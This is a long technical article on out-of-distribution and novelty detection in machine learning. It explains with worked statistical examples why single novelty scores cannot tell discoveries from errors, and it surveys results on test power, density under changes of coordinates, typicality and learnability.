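# Why out-of-distribution detection measures distance but not direction, and what that means for telling novel ideas from errors

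## What a novelty detector measures, and what direction means

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the data the model learned from. A detector computes a single number for each input, the novelty score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. A self-driving car can use the flag to hand control back to the driver when an input is unfamiliar, while an astronomer can use it to find strange objects in a survey and study them. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that an anomalous record may be a useless product of measurement error or may lead to a new insight, as with a cancer patient who survives for a very long time.

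A small example contains most of the problem. An instrument's normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the density of a reading $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2}.$$

Suppose a model expects an instrument's readings to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the instrument gives one reading of +3 and another of −3. Both are three units from the mean, and because the density depends on the square of that distance, both have density 0.0044. Both also have a surprisal of 5.42 nats. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to an observation, with density used in place of probability for continuous readings, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the +3 came from a real effect that nobody knew about and the −3 from a loose wire in the sensor, swapping the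 two causes would not change the density, distance or surprisal of either reading.

The score lacks two pieces of information that are easy to confuse. It omits the sign of the reading, which can be recovered from the raw data. It also doesn't show which reading is the discovery, and because the raw data doesn't show that either, someone has to open the instrument and look at the wire.

### Thresholds, false alarms and kinds of shift

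An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2025) frames the decision between the two as a hypothesis test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that $x$ comes from the training distribution $P$, and the alternative is that it comes from some $Q$ in a family of other distributions. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the score falls beyond the threshold. In practice, the family often includes almost any distribution other than $P$, so a rejection gives little information about which one $x$ came from.

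Normal data alone are enough to set the threshold. In the example, about 95% of normal readings lie between −1.96 and +1.96, so a detector that flags everything outside that range has a false-positive rate (the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags) of about 5%. Power is the share of foreign inputs it flags, and calculating it requires specifying what those inputs look like. Suppose that discoveries follow a bell curve centered on +3 and faults follow one centered on −3, each with standard deviation 1. The detector then flags 85% of the discoveries and 85% of the faults.

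Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The novelty score's AUROC is 0.97 for separating either discoveries or faults from normal readings, but 0.5 for separating discoveries from faults. The raw readings, which include the sign, separate discoveries from faults almost perfectly.

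Much of the literature uses the opposite convention. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) both treat ID inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is a foreign input that the detector accepts. The second paper reports an average false-positive rate of 29.15% for one detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the terms above, that is a power of about 71% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

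Researchers also sort departures by kind. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels follow the same rule. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes absent from training. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, because "dog" is still the correct label. A fox is a semantic shift, because neither label is correct. The two shifts can occur together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes, while noting that OOD benchmarks do not specify which shift they are meant to capture.

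Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that developers usually want a classifier to cope with covariate shift and to decline to answer under semantic shift. In high-risk work such as medical imaging, they may prefer it to reject any input that departs from the training data. But neither kind of shift corresponds to truth or error. The fox may be an animal that nobody expected in that valley, or somebody may have uploaded the file to the wrong folder.

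### The main scores

Most of the well-known scores start from an ordinary trained classifier. For an input $x$ it computes one raw number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline. With the sign arranged so that larger means more novel, the score is

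$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x).$$

An unfamiliar input should leave the probability more spread out over the classes, but the effect can be small in absolute terms. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score still worked (AUROC 0.90 on that noise) because real digits mostly got even higher probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the top probability to find familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.93 for finding these errors and 0.96 for finding foreign inputs. A low top probability can therefore mean either that the input is foreign or that the classifier misread an ordinary one.

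Softmax itself loses something. Add the same constant to every logit and the probabilities do not move. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps that overall level:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Energy is low when at least one logit is large, and training lowers it for normal inputs. In one pair, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, too close for a threshold to separate usefully, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

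Other scores work one step further back, with the internal vector $z(x)$ from which the classifier computes its logits. The space of such vectors is the feature space. Distances there tend to follow meaning better than distances between raw pixels, where, as Ruff and colleagues point out, a dog can lie closer to a cat with similar fur than some breeds of cat lie to each other. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian cloud to each class, with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest cloud:

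$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c\, (z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives a deviation more weight where normal data vary little. With one class and one dimension, the formula reduces to $(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, which is 9 for both instrument readings.

Real feature clouds need not be Gaussian, and when Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on theirs, every class failed it. Their nearest-neighbour score assumes no shape. It rescales each vector to length one, giving $\bar z(x)$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector:

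$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \bar z(x) - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

For CIFAR-10 they used $k = 50$, so an input counts as novel if even its fiftieth-nearest neighbour is far away.

The last two scores come from models of the inputs themselves, which don't need class labels. If such a model assigns density $p(x)$, the negative log-density $-\log p(x)$ is the surprisal, which some learning agents also use as a reward for exploring. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point where the density of normal data is at or below a small threshold. However, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that several kinds of model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher density to house numbers. In one of them, the surprisal was 2.39 bits per pixel value for house numbers and 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. An input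 can therefore be foreign to the training data without being improbable under the model, which is a separate problem from telling whether the input is good or bad.

Reconstruction error uses a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it as $r(x)$:

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - r(x) \rVert.$$

Because the network is trained only on normal inputs, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, although Ruff and colleagues warn that it reconstructs some anomalies well. This formula shows the loss of direction most plainly. The difference $x - r(x)$ is a vector, which for an image shows where the reconstruction failed, but the double bars keep only its length.

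### What "symmetric" means here

Only some novelty detectors give the same score to equal and opposite displacements from a centre. A score $s$ is mirror-symmetric about a centre $\mu$ if $s(\mu + d) = s(\mu - d)$ for every displacement $d$. The bell curve has this property, and so does the Mahalanobis distance to a single class mean.

Many models have asymmetric densities, but a density score can still be the same on both sides of the peak. Consider the wait for the second customer at a counter where customers arrive at random, one a minute on average. A wait of $t$ minutes has density $t e^{-t}$, which peaks at one minute. The density is 0.15 two minutes above the peak and zero two minutes below it, where the wait would be negative, so the score distinguishes those two points. But waits of 0.11 minutes and 3.58 minutes both have density 0.10 and surprisal 2.3 nats, so the score alone can't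 show whether the wait was short or long.

Mirror symmetry is a special case of a more general fact. If $s(x) = s(x')$, then every decision that depends on the input only through $s$ is the same for $x$ and $x'$, however they differ. For single inputs this is close to a tautology (a proof for whole distributions takes more work). How much information is lost depends on how many inputs share a score. On a line, often only two points do, and one extra bit, the sign, would tell them apart. But the image vectors that Sun and colleagues use have 512 numbers each, and around a single mean in a space of that size, the points at a given Mahalanobis distance form a surface of 511 dimensions.

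A score can recover some direction once somebody specifies the alternatives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For the bell curve around +3 against the one around −3, it equals $e^{6x}$, so a reading of +3 favours the first curve by about 66 million to one. But somebody has to know where to put the two curves, and they still can't tell from the ratio which curve describes readings from the loose wire.

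The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can look like another way out, because it is famously asymmetric. It compares two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx.$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. The divergence between the instrument's normal curve and a curve with the same mean and twice the standard deviation is 0.32 nats one way and 0.81 the other. The results differ because each averages over readings from a different distribution, and the difference doesn't show which distribution is better. The divergence is never negative, and it is 4.5 nats from the normal curve to either the curve around +3 or the curve around −3.

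### Three senses of direction

"Direction" can mean at least three things, and a method that supplies one of them need not supply the others.

An input's direction in feature space is the way it differs from normal inputs. A bank's software may give two card payments the same score, one because the amount is far above what the customer usually spends and the other because the payment comes from a distant country. The transaction record shows this difference, so a fraud team that reads the record as well as the score can act on it.

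Direction toward truth or error is harder to determine. If a thermometer reads 41 °C, either the child has a dangerous fever or the thermometer is broken. No calculation on that reading can separate the two cases, because the reading is the same in both. A second thermometer would help more than a richer score, which would still be computed from the first reading alone.

Direction can also mean direction in time, toward or away from what later data look like. Two first names may each appear four times in this year's birth register, though one will be very common in ten years and the other is dying out. Older registers may offer a hint by showing which name has been rising, but only later ones can show which one becomes common. Likewise, a few odd readings today could be the start of drift, a gradual change in the normal data, or they could be contamination, foreign items mixed into the normal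 data.

### Overlapping words

Several research communities studied this problem separately, and their terms overlap but don't match exactly. Statisticians have studied outliers for centuries, according to Zimek and Filzmoser's *There and back again* (2018). Database researchers took up the subject much later and built scalable methods, whose scores soon could no longer be read directly as probabilities. The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" is recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it to Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Yang and colleagues date it to 2017, the year Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper was formally published.

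Some of the older terms do imply a direction, but it comes from the people using them. According to Yang and colleagues, people doing anomaly detection tend to regard what they find as erroneous, fraudulent or malicious, whereas those doing novelty detection value their finds as material for learning. Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, define the same two words differently. For them, a novelty is a new class related to the training classes, such as an unfamiliar breed for a classifier of dog breeds, and an anomaly is an input unrelated to any of them. Ruff and colleagues use a third set of definitions, which they illustrate with cats as the normal class. A dog is then an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly arisen breed is a novelty, which calls for an update of the model. They then set these distinctions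 aside because the methods for finding all three are "essentially the same".

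## What proofs show about a single novelty score

One line of algebra proves that the Mahalanobis score for a single class is mirror-symmetric. Reversing a displacement $d$ from the class mean $\mu$ gives

$$s(\mu-d) = (-d)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (-d) = d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d = s(\mu+d),$$

because the two minus signs cancel. Many other changes leave the score alone too. If an analyst first rescales the feature space so that the cloud of normal inputs becomes round, the score is just the squared length of the displacement, and any rotation about the mean preserves it.

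With several classes, the score is not symmetric everywhere, because it uses only the nearest class. Suppose two classes in a one-dimensional feature space are centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The values 3 and −3 both score 9, but 7 scores 9 and −7 scores 49, because 7 is nearer to the second class. The score depends on direction here only because of the second class's position, which doesn't indicate whether the input at −7 is a discovery.

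### Distributions that one score cannot separate

Softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour scores have no such symmetry, so they need a more general argument. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) provides one that covers any function that turns an input into a single number, even if its designer knows the normal distribution $P$ perfectly. The argument requires only that different inputs share the same score over some range of scores that normal inputs reach. Then there is another distribution $Q$ against which the test's power equals its false-positive rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5. Jaziri and colleagues extended the result to two distributions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which differ from $P$ and from each other but give the score exactly the same distribution.

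The construction is easy to follow on the instrument example, with the size of the reading, $|x|$, as the score. First, group the inputs by score. The inputs that share a score $t$ form a level set, and for $t=3$ the level set contains +3 and −3. Next, split each level set into two pieces, $A_t$ and $B_t$, that both have some probability under $P$. Here $A_t$ can be the positive reading and $B_t$ the negative one, with probability one half each. Then pick a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, multiply the probability of $A_t$ by it, and rescale so that the total is one again:

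$$q_1(x \mid t) = \begin{cases} \lambda\, p(x \mid t)/C_t & x \in A_t \\ p(x \mid t)/C_t & x \in B_t \end{cases} \qquad C_t = \lambda P(A_t \mid t) + P(B_t \mid t).$$

With $\lambda = 1/2$, $C_t$ is 3/4, so the positive reading gets probability 1/3 and the negative one 2/3. For $Q_2$, we shrink $B_t$ instead. To sample an input from either distribution, we draw a score from its original distribution and then an input from the reweighted level set.

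Probability has moved only between inputs with equal scores, so the distribution of the score is the same as before. If $R$ is the set of scores that trigger a flag, then

$$Q_1(s \in R) = Q_2(s \in R) = P(s \in R).$$

The first two terms are the power against $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and the last is the false-positive rate. A detector that flags readings beyond ±1.96 will flag 5% of the readings from a healthy instrument, and also 5% of those from an instrument that reads negative twice as often as positive, or the reverse.

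No test could reliably catch those biased instruments from one reading. The density under $Q_1$ is never more than 4/3 of the normal density, so no test with a 5% false-positive rate can have power above 6.7%. But Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the score fails even though one input contains enough information to tell foreign from normal. Let each normal input be a pair of independent standard normal numbers, and use the log density as the score. The density depends only on the distance from the origin. Now move every point $(x_1, x_2)$ to a point $(z, z)$ at the same distance, so that (3, 1) goes to about (2.24, 2.24). Its surprisal is 6.84 nats before and after. All the foreign points lie on a diagonal line, where a normal point has probability zero of landing, so checking whether the two numbers are equal would identify them. The log density still has an AUROC of 0.5.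 Similarly, every face of a fair die has probability 1/6, so a loaded die that always lands on six has the same surprisal on every roll as a fair one.

In these examples, the detector misses the foreign inputs. When the task is to tell discoveries from errors, a detector may well flag both. The construction covers this case if it starts from a distribution of foreign inputs instead of $P$. Reweighting inside the level sets then produces two foreign populations that the detector flags equally often and cannot tell apart, like the instrument's discoveries around +3 and faults around −3.

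The proposition applies only when different inputs share a score, so it does not apply if the score is the signed reading itself. A flag, though, is either yes or no, so many inputs share each answer. Once an engineer has fixed a threshold, the detector will always miss any foreign source whose inputs all fall in the accepted region. Every detector therefore has blind spots, but the proof doesn't show where they are or whether the novelties found in practice fall into them.

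### The best test needs an alternative

Statisticians have known since 1933 what the best test looks like when both sources are fully specified. Let $p$ be the density of normal inputs and $q$ the density of foreign ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Tebbs sets out in course notes, identifies the most powerful test at a given false-positive rate as the one that flags $x$ when

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > k,$$

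with $k$ chosen to give that rate. It works like shopping on a budget. Flagging a small region around $x$ costs false alarms in proportion to $p(x)$ and buys power in proportion to $q(x)$, so the best use of a 5% budget is to start where the ratio is highest and stop when the money runs out.

Suppose that normal readings follow $N(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that foreign ones follow $N(2,1)$. The likelihood ratio is

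$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = e^{2x-2},$$

which rises with $x$. The best test therefore flags every reading above a cutoff, and a false-positive rate of 5% puts the cutoff at 1.645. Of the foreign readings, 64% lie above it. Course notes from Stanford derive the same kind of rule for the average of several readings and any positive shift, so the tester needs to know the sign of the shift but not its size.

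A test on $|x|$ must flag both high and low readings. With cutoffs at ±1.96, it has power 0.52. Half its false alarms come from readings below −1.96, where normal readings are at least 370 times as common as foreign ones, so flagging those readings adds almost no power. A one-sided test in the wrong direction is far worse, with power of about 0.0001.

| Test, at a 5% false-positive rate | Power if readings shift by +2 | Power if readings shift by −2 |
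|---|---|---|
| Flag readings above 1.645 | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| Flag readings below −1.645 | 0.0001 | 0.64 |
| Flag readings beyond ±1.96 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For the shift of +2, the signed reading has an AUROC of 0.92 and its absolute value has an AUROC of 0.86. No other score computed from the reading can have a higher AUROC than 0.92, because the signed reading ranks cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio, which has the highest power at every false-positive rate.

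The two-sided test is a sensible choice when the sign is unknown. If +2 and −2 are equally likely, the foreign density is the average of the two curves, and its ratio to the normal density is $e^{-2}\cosh(2x)$. This ratio depends only on $|x|$ and rises with it, so the two-sided test is the Neyman–Pearson test for this alternative. Using a distance score therefore means assuming that foreign inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction.

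### The price of covering every direction

On a line, this assumption costs 12 points of power. The price is much higher when there are more directions to cover. Suppose a model represents each input by 100 independent numbers, all standard normal for normal inputs, and a foreign source shifts the mean by the same distance of 2 along one direction. A tester who knows the direction can measure each input along it and ignore everything else, which brings back the one-dimensional problem and its power of 0.64. The distance test adds up all 100 squares. For normal inputs the sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14, and the shift raises that average by only 4. The power falls to about 0.09. (With 10 numbers it would be 0.21.)

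For the distance test to get back to a power of 0.64, the shift would have to grow from 2 to about 5.6. *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) shows that for maximin tests, which have the best possible worst-case power, the distance needed to reach a given power grows as the fourth root of the number of dimensions. With sixteen times as many dimensions, a departure must therefore be twice as large to be detected with the same power.

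Perhaps a cleverer all-purpose test could do better than adding up squares. There is a ceiling on how much better. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that power is a limited supply which a test can only share out among directions. Let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate, and let $\beta_i$ be the power against a shift of size $K$ along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. For any test whatever, when normal inputs form a round Gaussian cloud,

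$$\sum_i (\beta_i - \alpha)^2 \le \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 2$, the right-hand side is 2.55, so a test can have power 0.64 in at most seven perpendicular directions. If a test spread its power evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, its power in each could be at most 0.21. Over 512 directions, the number of dimensions in the image vectors that Sun and colleagues used, the limit is 0.12. A real test may fall well below these limits.

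Janssen studied goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a whole sample follows a given distribution. The true distribution can differ from the given one in infinitely many directions, and Janssen showed that any test has nearly flat power, close to its false-positive rate, outside a finite-dimensional set of them. This includes tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which have a reputation for catching departures of every kind. More data lets a test detect smaller departures but doesn't change the trade-off between directions. Janssen recommends finding out which alternatives the tests in a software package detect best, and choosing a test with particular alternatives in mind. *On the lack of power of omnibus specification tests* reports the same limit for tests of whether a statistical model has the right form, and adds that researchers usually don't know which directions their test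 detects best.

Some evidence points the other way. Inglot, Kallenberg and Ledwina, in *Vanishing shortcoming of data driven Neyman's tests*, found that one family of tests is asymptotically efficient in infinitely many perpendicular directions, in a limit where the false-positive rate tends to zero and the alternatives approach the normal distribution. Bickel, Ritov and Stoker (2006), in *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses*, built tests that have some power in every direction and let the user concentrate most of it on the alternatives that matter. Both results rely on large samples, so they are more useful for testing a thousand readings together than for classifying a single photograph. The second also requires the user to decide which alternatives matter.

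### A worse model of normal data can detect better

A developer who has only normal data can't compute the likelihood ratio, and the most accurate model of those data doesn't always give the best detector available. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with the same two curves, $N(0,1)$ for normal readings and $N(2,1)$ for foreign ones. They model the normal readings with a bell curve that has standard deviation 1 and an adjustable centre $m$, and they flag readings that have low density under the model. This is equivalent to ranking readings by $|x-m|$.

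At $m=0$ the model is exactly right and has an AUROC of 0.86. At $m=-1$ it misplaces the normal data by a whole standard deviation, yet its AUROC rises to 0.92. Li and colleagues show that detection is best as $m$ goes to minus infinity, where the fit becomes infinitely bad. When $m$ is far to the left, higher readings are almost always farther from it, so the model ranks readings in almost the same order as their signed values. The error has turned a two-sided test into a one-sided test for high readings, which happens to be where the foreign readings are. If the foreign readings were centred on −2 instead, the model with $m=-1$ would have an AUROC of 0.5, while the correct model would still have 0.86.

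Zhang and colleagues generalize this argument. If $p(x)/q(x)$ has a finite integral, one can construct a false model of the normal data whose density is proportional to it. Flagging inputs with low density under this model is the same as flagging by the likelihood ratio, which no test based on the true $p$ alone can beat. They also tested the idea on images, using as normal data the output of Glow, a published image generator whose exact density they could compute. They briefly trained a smaller model on 40,000 of these images. It fitted them worse than the true density did (3.67 bits per pixel value against 3.45) but separated them better from photographs of celebrities (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

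The probability that an input is foreign depends on a ratio, which Li and colleagues write as $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. A density model of normal data estimates only the denominator, so a better estimate may improve or worsen the ranking, depending on the unspecified numerator.

Nalisnick and colleagues reported that density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher density to images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely due to estimation error than to the effect just described, and even a tiny error can be enough. Suppose the normal data consist of a million equally likely items and the foreign data of 10,000 others. A model that wrongly gives 1% of its probability to the foreign items, spread evenly, will rate each of them slightly more probable than any normal item. Its average log-probability on normal data would be only about 0.01 lower than a perfect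 model's, at −13.83 instead of −13.82. It would still be an excellent generator, producing a foreign item in only about one of every hundred draws.

### Density changes with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density would be an unreliable guide to anomalies even if it were estimated without error, because it depends on how someone chose to represent the data.

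Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose sides are equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3 centimetres. Measured by side, every tile has density 0.5, and none is more surprising than another. Measured by area, the smallest tile has density 0.25 and the largest 0.083, so the largest now looks the most anomalous. The tiles are the same and the two measurements carry the same information. What changed is that squaring spreads the large values further apart, and density falls where points spread out. For an invertible change of coordinates $z = f(x)$, the rule is

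$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x) \right|^{-1}.$$

A change of coordinates can make every reading equally surprising. Replacing each instrument reading with its percentile among normal readings, for example, turns +3 into 0.9987. The percentiles of normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every reading has density 1 and surprisal zero. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar map exists for many-dimensional data under mild conditions. They also prove a stronger result: for any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density of each point equal $s(x)$. The change stretches the last coordinate by the factor $p(x)/s(x)$ at each point, where $p(x)$ is the original density, and leaves the other coordinates alone. Someone could therefore choose $s$ to make a particular fault look normal.

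Requiring the data to keep a familiar overall shape does not help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous map that leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of two chosen points, one ordinary and one anomalous.

These maps are contrived, but ordinary data formats also involve choices made without anomalies in mind. Le Lan and Dinh built a picture from pixels that were nearly all close to black, with white ones about a thousand times rarer. The black shades filled a thousand times as much of the colour space as the whites, so the two densities were equal, and a perfect density model flagged a certain dark grey instead of the white pixels a person would pick out as odd. The choice of categories has a similar effect on categorical data. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of breed frequencies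 will typically treat any dog as 100 times more anomalous than any cat, though a user looking for other animals would want both to count as normal.

Zhang and colleagues answer that if normal inputs never occur in some region, their density there is zero in any coordinates. They think it reasonable to assume that house numbers lie in such a region for CIFAR-10, since nobody would expect to find one however many photographs they sampled. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption cannot be tested. Even if it is true, it helps only a detector that has learned where the density is zero, and the models in question assign positive density to every image.

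### Typicality, several scores and assumed backgrounds

Nalisnick and colleagues responded to their finding by changing the test. In a round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 10 standard deviations away from it. The region where they fall is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging inputs outside this set, which in practice means inputs whose surprisal is unusually far above or below the average. If the cloud is centred at zero, this test would flag an input of 100 zeros, which a density test would accept.

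The test relies on foreign inputs having unusual surprisal. When they don't, it has little power. Against the hidden shift of 2 in 100 dimensions, its power is about 0.07, slightly less than the distance test's, because some of its false alarms come from inputs that are too close to the centre. It fails completely against the points that Zhang and colleagues moved onto a diagonal line, because it uses only the density, which those moves preserve. In the paper that proposed it, the test succeeded on many of the hard pairs of image collections, but results for the same pair varied drastically between kinds of model.

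Zhang and colleagues question why the typical set should be the standard. They consider long strings of ones and zeros in which each digit is a one with probability 75%. The typical strings have close to 75% ones. For strings of length 100, the string of all ones isn't typical, though it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular string with 75 ones. Replacing one of those strings with the all-ones string keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable, but an ordinary-looking string then counts as foreign. Li and colleagues make the related objection that a point can be typical by one measure and atypical by another. The point at the centre of the Gaussian cloud has an atypical length, but the average of its coordinates is perfectly typical. A vector of 100 ones has exactly the typical length, 10, but its average is ten standard deviations too high. Zhang and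 colleagues suggest that typicality tests succeed because they correct a known fault of density models, which give some foreign images too much density.

Another response is to compute several scores, which works well when each input is a single number. Running one test for high readings and another for low ones, each at a 2.5% false-positive rate, flags the same readings as the two-sided test, and recording which test fired also preserves the sign. Jaziri and colleagues build a detector on a broader version of this idea, keeping many statistics of each input. Their proposition still applies to a list of scores, as long as different inputs can produce the same list. Ten scores computed from a vector of 512 numbers will usually leave 502 dimensions in which the vector can move without changing any score.

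More tests also mean more chances of a false alarm, so each test must be stricter. In the 100-dimensional example, a tester could check every coordinate separately, with a false-positive rate of 0.05% for each to keep the total just under 5%. The power is then 0.11 if the shift of 2 falls entirely on one coordinate, a little better than the distance test's 0.09, but 0.06 if the shift is spread evenly over all 100. Using a battery of tests therefore means assuming that foreign inputs stand out on one of the quantities someone chose to measure.

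The remaining reply is to use a likelihood ratio, with an assumed background density standing in for the unknown distribution of foreign inputs. Zhang and colleagues list several backgrounds that researchers have tried, including a model trained on deliberately perturbed normal data, a general-purpose image compressor and a model of a very large, varied collection of images. The ratio has a clear advantage over density because a change of coordinates multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor and so leaves it unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh favour it for that reason, but call the background "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed". They add that plain density scoring amounts to a ratio against a uniform background, so it also contains a guess, though a hidden one. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, go further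 and defend the likelihood ratio as the principled method, not just a repair for density models.

Even a rough guess at the direction can beat the distance test. In the 100-dimensional example, any guess within about 81 degrees of the true direction does so, and a guess 60 degrees away has power 0.26, almost three times that of the distance test. But in 100 dimensions nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the true one, so a random guess falls within 81 degrees only about 7% of the time. A guess in the opposite direction has power 0.0001. Choosing a background therefore requires some knowledge of what foreign inputs look like.

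Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the kind of outlier is fully known in advance. They trained a density model called PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and used it to detect handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 0.097, meaning that it rated the digit as more normal than the clothing in about 90% of pairs. They then trained the same kind of model on both clothes and digits, to give high density to clothes and low density to digits. Its AUROC for detecting digits rose to 1.000, while its average log-density on new pictures of clothing fell only from −1550 to −1562.

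## What proofs and stream experiments show about drift without labels

Unlike the PixelCNN++ model that trained on digits, a deployed detector seldom gets examples of foreign inputs in advance. But it receives new inputs every day, usually without labels, and many inputs together may show a pattern that no single input shows. Whether that pattern can replace labels depends on what the developer can assume about the foreign inputs and on whether the normal inputs stay the same.

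### Learning from normal data alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the foreign inputs, no algorithm that trains only on normal data is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as the data grow.

To see why, suppose again that the instrument's foreign readings follow $N(2,1)$. The cutoff that makes the fewest errors depends on how common the foreign readings are. If they make up 1% of the total, the best rule flags readings above 3.3. At 50% the best cutoff is 1, and at 99% it is −1.3. The training data contain only normal readings and look the same in all three cases, so the algorithm cannot choose among the cutoffs. It also cannot rule out that the foreign readings are centred on −2, in which case it should flag low readings instead.

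Fang and colleagues turn the first of these difficulties into a formal condition. Let $\pi$ be the share of foreign inputs, $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ the share of normal inputs that a detector $h$ gets wrong, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of foreign inputs it gets wrong, and $R_\pi(h)$ its overall error rate. Detection is learnable only if, for every $\pi$,

$$\inf_h R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

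where "inf" means the lowest value that any available detector can reach. The right-hand side lets a different detector minimize each kind of error. Flagging nothing never wrongs a normal reading, and flagging everything never misses a foreign one, so for the instrument the right-hand side is zero. No single detector does both. When half the readings are foreign, the best one still gets 16% of them wrong, and the condition fails. It fails in the same way whenever normal and foreign inputs overlap and each kind of error can be brought to zero separately.

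This standard is so strict that a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 64% fails it, though such a detector might still be useful to an operator. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) loosened the standard by letting the algorithm know the foreign share in advance, which made some overlapping cases learnable. However, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved impossibility theorems for the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors.

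Even when normal and foreign readings never share a value, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. A thousand training readings still leave gaps, and a new reading that falls into one may be foreign or may be a normal value that hadn't come up yet. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable in this situation for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri extended the result to detectors of any complexity, and to algorithms with no limit on how many training examples they draw before stopping.

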